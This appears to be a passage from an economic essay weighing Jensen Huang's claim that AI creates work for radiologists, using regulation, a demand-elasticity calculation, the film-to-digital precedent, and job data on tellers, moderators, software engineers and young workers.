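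Malpractice insurance is another obstacle. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could produce many claims at once. Mousa found that contracts now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that one insurer, Berkley, has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR addresses this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's mistakes if the clinics follow the FDA's conditions. Other companies could do the same if they trusted their products enough, so insurance is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove.

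These rules prevent hospitals from replacing the radiologist, though they allow AI to make each reading faster. A radiologist who is liable for the result also has good reason to check everything the software produces.

### The dispute over Mitchell Katz's claim

Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospital system, thinks regulation is now the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he said at a forum on 25 March 2026, provided that hospitals challenged the regulators. He proposed that AI read mammograms first and that radiologists check only the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. If he is right, the law is protecting jobs that AI could already take, and we can learn little from radiology about jobs without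 such protection.

Two other hospital chiefs on the panel supported him. David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center network said that when its AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That would be impressive, but the error rate depends on how long the hospital followed the women, since a missed cancer can take a year or more to become apparent.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that "confidently uninformed hospital administrators are a danger to patients" and that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately lead to deaths. He surely overstates the danger, given the Swedish results. But Katz's plan goes beyond what the Swedish researchers tested, because no person would look at the mammograms that AI judged normal, which are the great majority. The Swedish researchers kept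 a radiologist in the process, and their lead author, Kristina Lång, considers it essential that a radiologist make every final diagnosis.

Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, replied to Katz at a conference on 12 April. He said that the technology wasn't ready and that replacing radiologists would save too little to matter, because their pay makes up less than 1 percent of the system's $9.2 billion budget (AuntMinnie's *ARRS*). The savings argument is irrelevant to whether AI can read mammograms, and it may not deter hospital chiefs, since 1 percent of that budget is $92 million a year.

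## When automating a task creates more work for people

AI can make reading scans faster even where rules require a physician to read every one. Huang's argument therefore depends on how much the number of scans grows. Faster reading creates more work for radiologists only if that growth is enough to make up for the labour AI saves on each scan. Lower prices alone are unlikely to produce that much growth. Shorter waits might, and the switch from film to digital images is Huang's best precedent. Evidence from other occupations is mixed, with the worst results for young workers.

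### How much demand has to grow

Total labour equals the number of units produced multiplied by the human labour per unit, as the blog Continuations explains. If AI saves 18 percent of the labour per scan and hospitals do 10 percent more scans, they need about 10 percent fewer radiologists. Employment rises only if demand grows by more than enough to offset the saving. Economists call this the Jevons paradox: using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. William Stanley Jevons noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. In Huang's argument, the resource is radiologists' labour.

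Suppose AI saves a share *s* of the radiologist's labour in each scan, and radiologists' pay makes up a share *w* of the scan's price. If hospitals pass on the whole saving, the price falls by the fraction *ws*. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If *e* is constant, employment changes by this factor:

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *ws*)^(−*e*)

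Employment rises if the fraction of the original labour each scan still needs, multiplied by the factor by which the number of scans grows, is greater than 1.

An AI that halves reading time would make *s* 0.18 if reading is 36 percent of the job, as in the 2012 study of three hospitals, and the other work grows in line with the number of scans. If radiologists' pay were the whole price (*w* = 1), employment would rise whenever *e* was above 1. But the price also covers the scanner, the building and the technologist. If pay is 30 percent of the price, an illustrative figure, the price falls by 5.4 percent and *e* must exceed about 3.6 for employment to rise. At that elasticity, a 10 percent price cut would increase the number of scans by about 46 percent. Demand is probably much less sensitive than that, since insured patients pay only part of the bill and their doctors decide which scans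 to order.

The table repeats the calculation for larger savings, including the British estimate that reading is 48 percent of the job.

| What AI does | Labour saved per scan | Extra scans needed to keep employment level | Elasticity needed if pay is 30% of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves reading time (reading is 36% of the job) | 18% | 22% | 3.6 |
| Does all the reading (36% of the job) | 36% | 56% | 3.9 |
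| Does all the reading (48% of the job) | 48% | 92% | 4.2 |
| Does nearly the whole job | 90% | 900% | 7.3 |
| Does the whole job | 100% | No number is enough | None is enough |

When *s* reaches 1, no jobs remain however much demand grows, because any number of scans multiplied by no labour is still no labour. (If *w* is also 1, the formula breaks down, because scans become free and demand becomes infinite. No hospital can scan an infinite number of patients.)

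A 22 percent rise in scans would offset an 18 percent saving whether it came from lower prices or another cause, such as an ageing population. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. If that figure means the total number of scans, hospitals would have needed slightly more radiologists even if AI had halved reading time everywhere and cheaper reading had attracted no extra patients. The growth in the number of radiologists therefore can't confirm Huang's mechanism.

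Continuations adds that the mechanism needs competition, because a monopolist can keep the saving as profit instead of cutting prices. Many hospitals have few rivals nearby, and Huang seems to expect them to keep the saving. In the interview passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *With AI, why do we still have radiologists?*, he says that hospitals can see more patients and are "making more money", but he doesn't mention cheaper scans. If so, something other than lower prices must bring in the extra patients, and the obvious candidate is time.

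### Shorter waits and the switch from film

Long waits for reports discourage doctors from ordering scans, as high prices do. A doctor who has to decide on treatment today has little use for a report that arrives in three days, even if the scan is free. Mousa reports that after hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients the emergency department had sent home, and from 84 hours to 35 for patients admitted to the hospital.

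At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of the change. Keeping the same number of radiologists busy would therefore have required equally large increases in imaging. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60 percent from 2000 to 2008. Doctor visits did not rise as much, but each visit led to more imaging. Whole-body CT, which doctors had once reserved for exceptional trauma cases, became a common choice. Mousa says hospitals laid off no radiologists.

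This is good evidence that faster imaging can increase demand a great deal. The 60 percent growth in imaging is more than enough to offset the X-ray saving but not the CT saving, unless CT grew faster than imaging as a whole, which it may well have. The comparison is rough because it compares one Canadian hospital with a whole country, and scanners were also getting faster in those years. Radiologists still read every scan after images became digital, so the precedent fits assistive AI much better than autonomous AI.

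Huang's condition is far easier to meet if faster reading also shortens waits. If AI halves reading time and waits also halve, the number of scans needs to rise only about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent cut in the wait to offset the labour saved. But waits will halve only if reading causes the delay, and many hospitals are also short of technologists.

Huang often calls this unmet demand a "backlog". A backlog is a fixed quantity of work, so hospitals will need extra staff only until they clear it. The extra jobs will last only if doctors keep ordering more scans once the wait is short, as they did after the switch from film.

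### What economists make of radiology

Economists have mostly been answering Hinton or discussing AI in general, and journalists have connected their views to Huang's. Christoph Herpfer of the University of Virginia, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed about Hinton's forecast, comes closest to Huang. If AI takes over one or two of a doctor's tasks, Herpfer says, "you just expand the time you spend on the other tasks", and the job survives until AI can do all of them. Huang could also be right for this reason, because if radiologists spend the time they save on longer consultations, the labour per scan hardly falls and hospitals need as many radiologists as before. But someone has to pay for the consultations, and Herpfer is talking about whether the job survives, not how many people hold it.

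Noah Smith made similar points in *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (Smith, 2025), published in October 2025, before Huang's earliest known use of the example. He argues that AI engineers know what their models can do but not what radiologists do all day, so they will be slow to build systems for the rest of the job. David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already told the *New York Times* that such forecasts "often underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do" (Daniel, 2025, *Your A.I. radiologist will not be with you soon*).

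The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan goes further, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He says he knows of no identified task that radiologists do better than AI, yet the profession keeps growing, so perhaps a job is more than a bundle of tasks. He suspects that few people could divide their own job into tasks and be sure that automating each one would automate the whole job. This is a fair warning about the formula, since the last few percent of *s* may be very hard to reach, but radiology is a poor example. Most of the software in hospitals looks for only one finding at a time, which explains why the profession has survived even if a job is just a bundle of tasks.

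In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson examine which tasks a machine takes over, rather than how many. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Software did the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so wages rose 39 percent while employment fell 32 percent. Machines took over the skilled part of the inventory clerks' work, tracking stock and working out prices. Almost anyone could do the rest, and wages fell 13 percent while employment rose 175 percent. They found the same pattern across 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018. When a job's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, wages rose 18 percent and employment tended to fall.

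This complicates Huang's use of rising headcount as good news, because an occupation can grow even as machines make its work easier and worse paid. Reading scans is among the most expert things radiologists do. If AI took it over and the law let less-trained staff do the rest, radiology could employ more people at lower pay, as happened with inventory clerks. Radiologists' rising pay suggests that this hasn't begun.

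In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Autor (2026) also considers what happens when *s* reaches 1 across the whole economy. In his account, workers share in growth as long as some essential tasks still need them, because those tasks are a bottleneck for everything else. Once computers can do every task, people can still work, but their work is worth only as much as the computing it saves. Autor writes that "there is plenty of work" in this case but that it no longer matters whether humans do it, so Huang's claim that there is always more to do could be true without being much comfort.

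Gans, who compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, is more reassured. He reasons that a live canary shows the air is safe, although a dead one proves little because canaries can die for many reasons. But he says in the same article that AI diagnosis has "a very small footprint" and works in only a minority of cases. Radiologists have therefore had too little exposure to AI for their continued employment to show that other jobs are safe.

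### Whether radiology is a special case

In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, West (2025) argues that the law, billing and malpractice insurance protect radiologists in ways that most workers can't count on. West had a chatbot pick ten AI radiology products at random and then checked each by hand. Patients could not legally use any of them without a professional. Only one had a billing code, and hospitals could charge under it only if a person also did some of the work. West also measures demand for radiologists by their pay rather than their numbers. Pay has risen, so demand probably hasn't weakened, but West would credit these protections rather than any benefit from AI.

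Ten products is a small sample, and one of them helps ultrasound technologists rather than radiologists. A commenter objected that patients would never buy AI readings, and that the real threat is a hospital sending its scans to an AI company. The commenter added that regulators may forbid AI-only reading because the software isn't good enough, in which case the rules partly reflect the technology's limits. West replied that what matters is whether the user is licensed. He noted that the law also stops businesses from supplying glasses without an optometrist's examination, so a product can be quite safe and still need a professional.

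Other readers thought West had underestimated how common such protection is. One said that doctors have always guarded entry to their profession and that other workers will fight just as hard. Another, commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, suggested excluding manual jobs that can't be automated without better robots and office jobs that exist because law or custom requires a human. The commenter, who admitted to not having done the calculation, thought this would leave "a surprisingly narrow set of jobs" at risk.

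If these readers are right, radiology does resemble many other skilled jobs, but the resemblance gives Huang's argument little support. He concludes that automation creates demand for workers, while they conclude that workers keep their jobs where rules prevent automation, and legislators can change those rules.

### Tellers, accountants and content moderators

Earlier automation has not affected all occupations in the same way. Angelo (2026), in *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, notes that cash machines didn't expand bank-teller employment in the long run. Kiernan, in *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, writes that banks are replacing tellers with hybrid roles that require more digital and problem-solving skill. This is bad news for the workers without degrees who used to start as tellers. The purpose of the teller's job, serving bank customers,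 remains even as banks replace the job itself.

Both sides cite accountancy as evidence. Herpfer says that people expected spreadsheets to wipe out accountants in the 1990s, but that accountants moved into advisory work instead. Angelo says that accounting software "gutted bookkeeping jobs" while the industry grew, with the gains going to a smaller number of highly skilled accountants. Both accounts can be right, so Huang's argument may hold for an industry but not for many of the people in it. The fall in accounting clerks' employment fits Angelo's account.

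Content moderation is the clearest contrast with radiology. Machines make 94 percent of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram, according to Mousa. If every decision took a person the same time, the number of decisions would have to grow about 17-fold at Facebook and 50-fold at Instagram to employ as many moderators as without automation. The decisions left to people are probably harder, so the true multiples are lower. Moderation requires no licence and mistakes usually do little harm, so the companies could automate it as soon as the software was good enough. Mousa thinks many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs are more like radiology, with varied tasks, high stakes and elastic demand.

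Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, makes the most optimistic forecast. He expects cheaper legal, consulting and financial services to attract so many new customers that these fields employ more people, which he calls the Jevons employment effect. Slok wasn't discussing radiology or replying to Huang. Angelo objects that nobody knows how much demand for legal memos and financial models is unmet.

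### Software engineers, nurses and the 2026 job figures

Huang applies his argument to software engineers with even more confidence than to radiologists. He told Y Combinator's audience in July that companies have such a "backlog of ideas" that they will hire more engineers once AI writes the code, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Elsewhere he complained that pessimists assume the world wants a fixed billion lines of code a day, when "we need a trillion", according to Fortune (2026). If demand grew a thousandfold, engineers' jobs would be safe until AI saved 99.9 percent of the labour in each line. But people may want a trillion lines without being willing to pay for them. A commenter on Mousa's article pointed out that software developers lack radiologists' legal protection, so they are a much fairer test of Huang's theory.

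Early results of that test are mixed. Companies that share data with the pay-analysis firm Pave hired 9 percent more software engineers in 2025 than in 2024, according to Mediabistro. Angelo reports that Vanguard, the investment company, found in December 2025 that jobs and real wages had grown faster in the roughly 100 occupations most exposed to AI than in the rest of the labour market. Both findings support Huang's argument, although Pave counts hires, not total employment.

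Young workers have done worse. The Dallas Fed cited Stanford research showing that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent since 2022. A Stanford study from August 2026 put their employment about 19 percent below where it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. Unemployment is now higher among young tech workers than among tech workers in general. If AI does the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners, an occupation can grow while employing fewer of them.

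The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that, as of June, AI was removing a net 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects most, which include marketing, graphic design and customer service. That is about 130,000 a year, or less than 0.1 percent of the US workforce, and is down from the bank's previous estimate of 16,000 a month. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, but for only about 1,200 in that last month. Goldman also finds 319,000 more construction jobs linked to data centres than the normal trend predicts. Those jobs come from building the data centres, not from cheaper work attracting more customers, and they end when construction does.

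The small job losses so far are not enough to judge Huang's argument. Goldman expects AI to displace about 9 percent of US workers, or 15 million people, over the next decade. That is 125,000 a month, though it presumably includes people who will find other jobs. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so figures from a year without a recession may make Huang's argument look stronger than it is.

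Layoff figures also leave out the people whom companies never hire. In November the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Even so, Huang's argument predicts the opposite, that office work in general should be growing fastest where AI saves the most labour.

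Nurses are a safer example for Huang, but a weaker test of his argument. AI may take over much of their paperwork, but most of their other work is physical and requires a licence, so *s* is likely to stay small. The consultancy McKinsey expects much of the growth in US jobs over the next decade to be in healthcare (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026, *Workforce in motion*). An ageing population would need more nurses with or without AI, so a rise in their number would be no better evidence for Huang's mechanism than the rise in radiologists.
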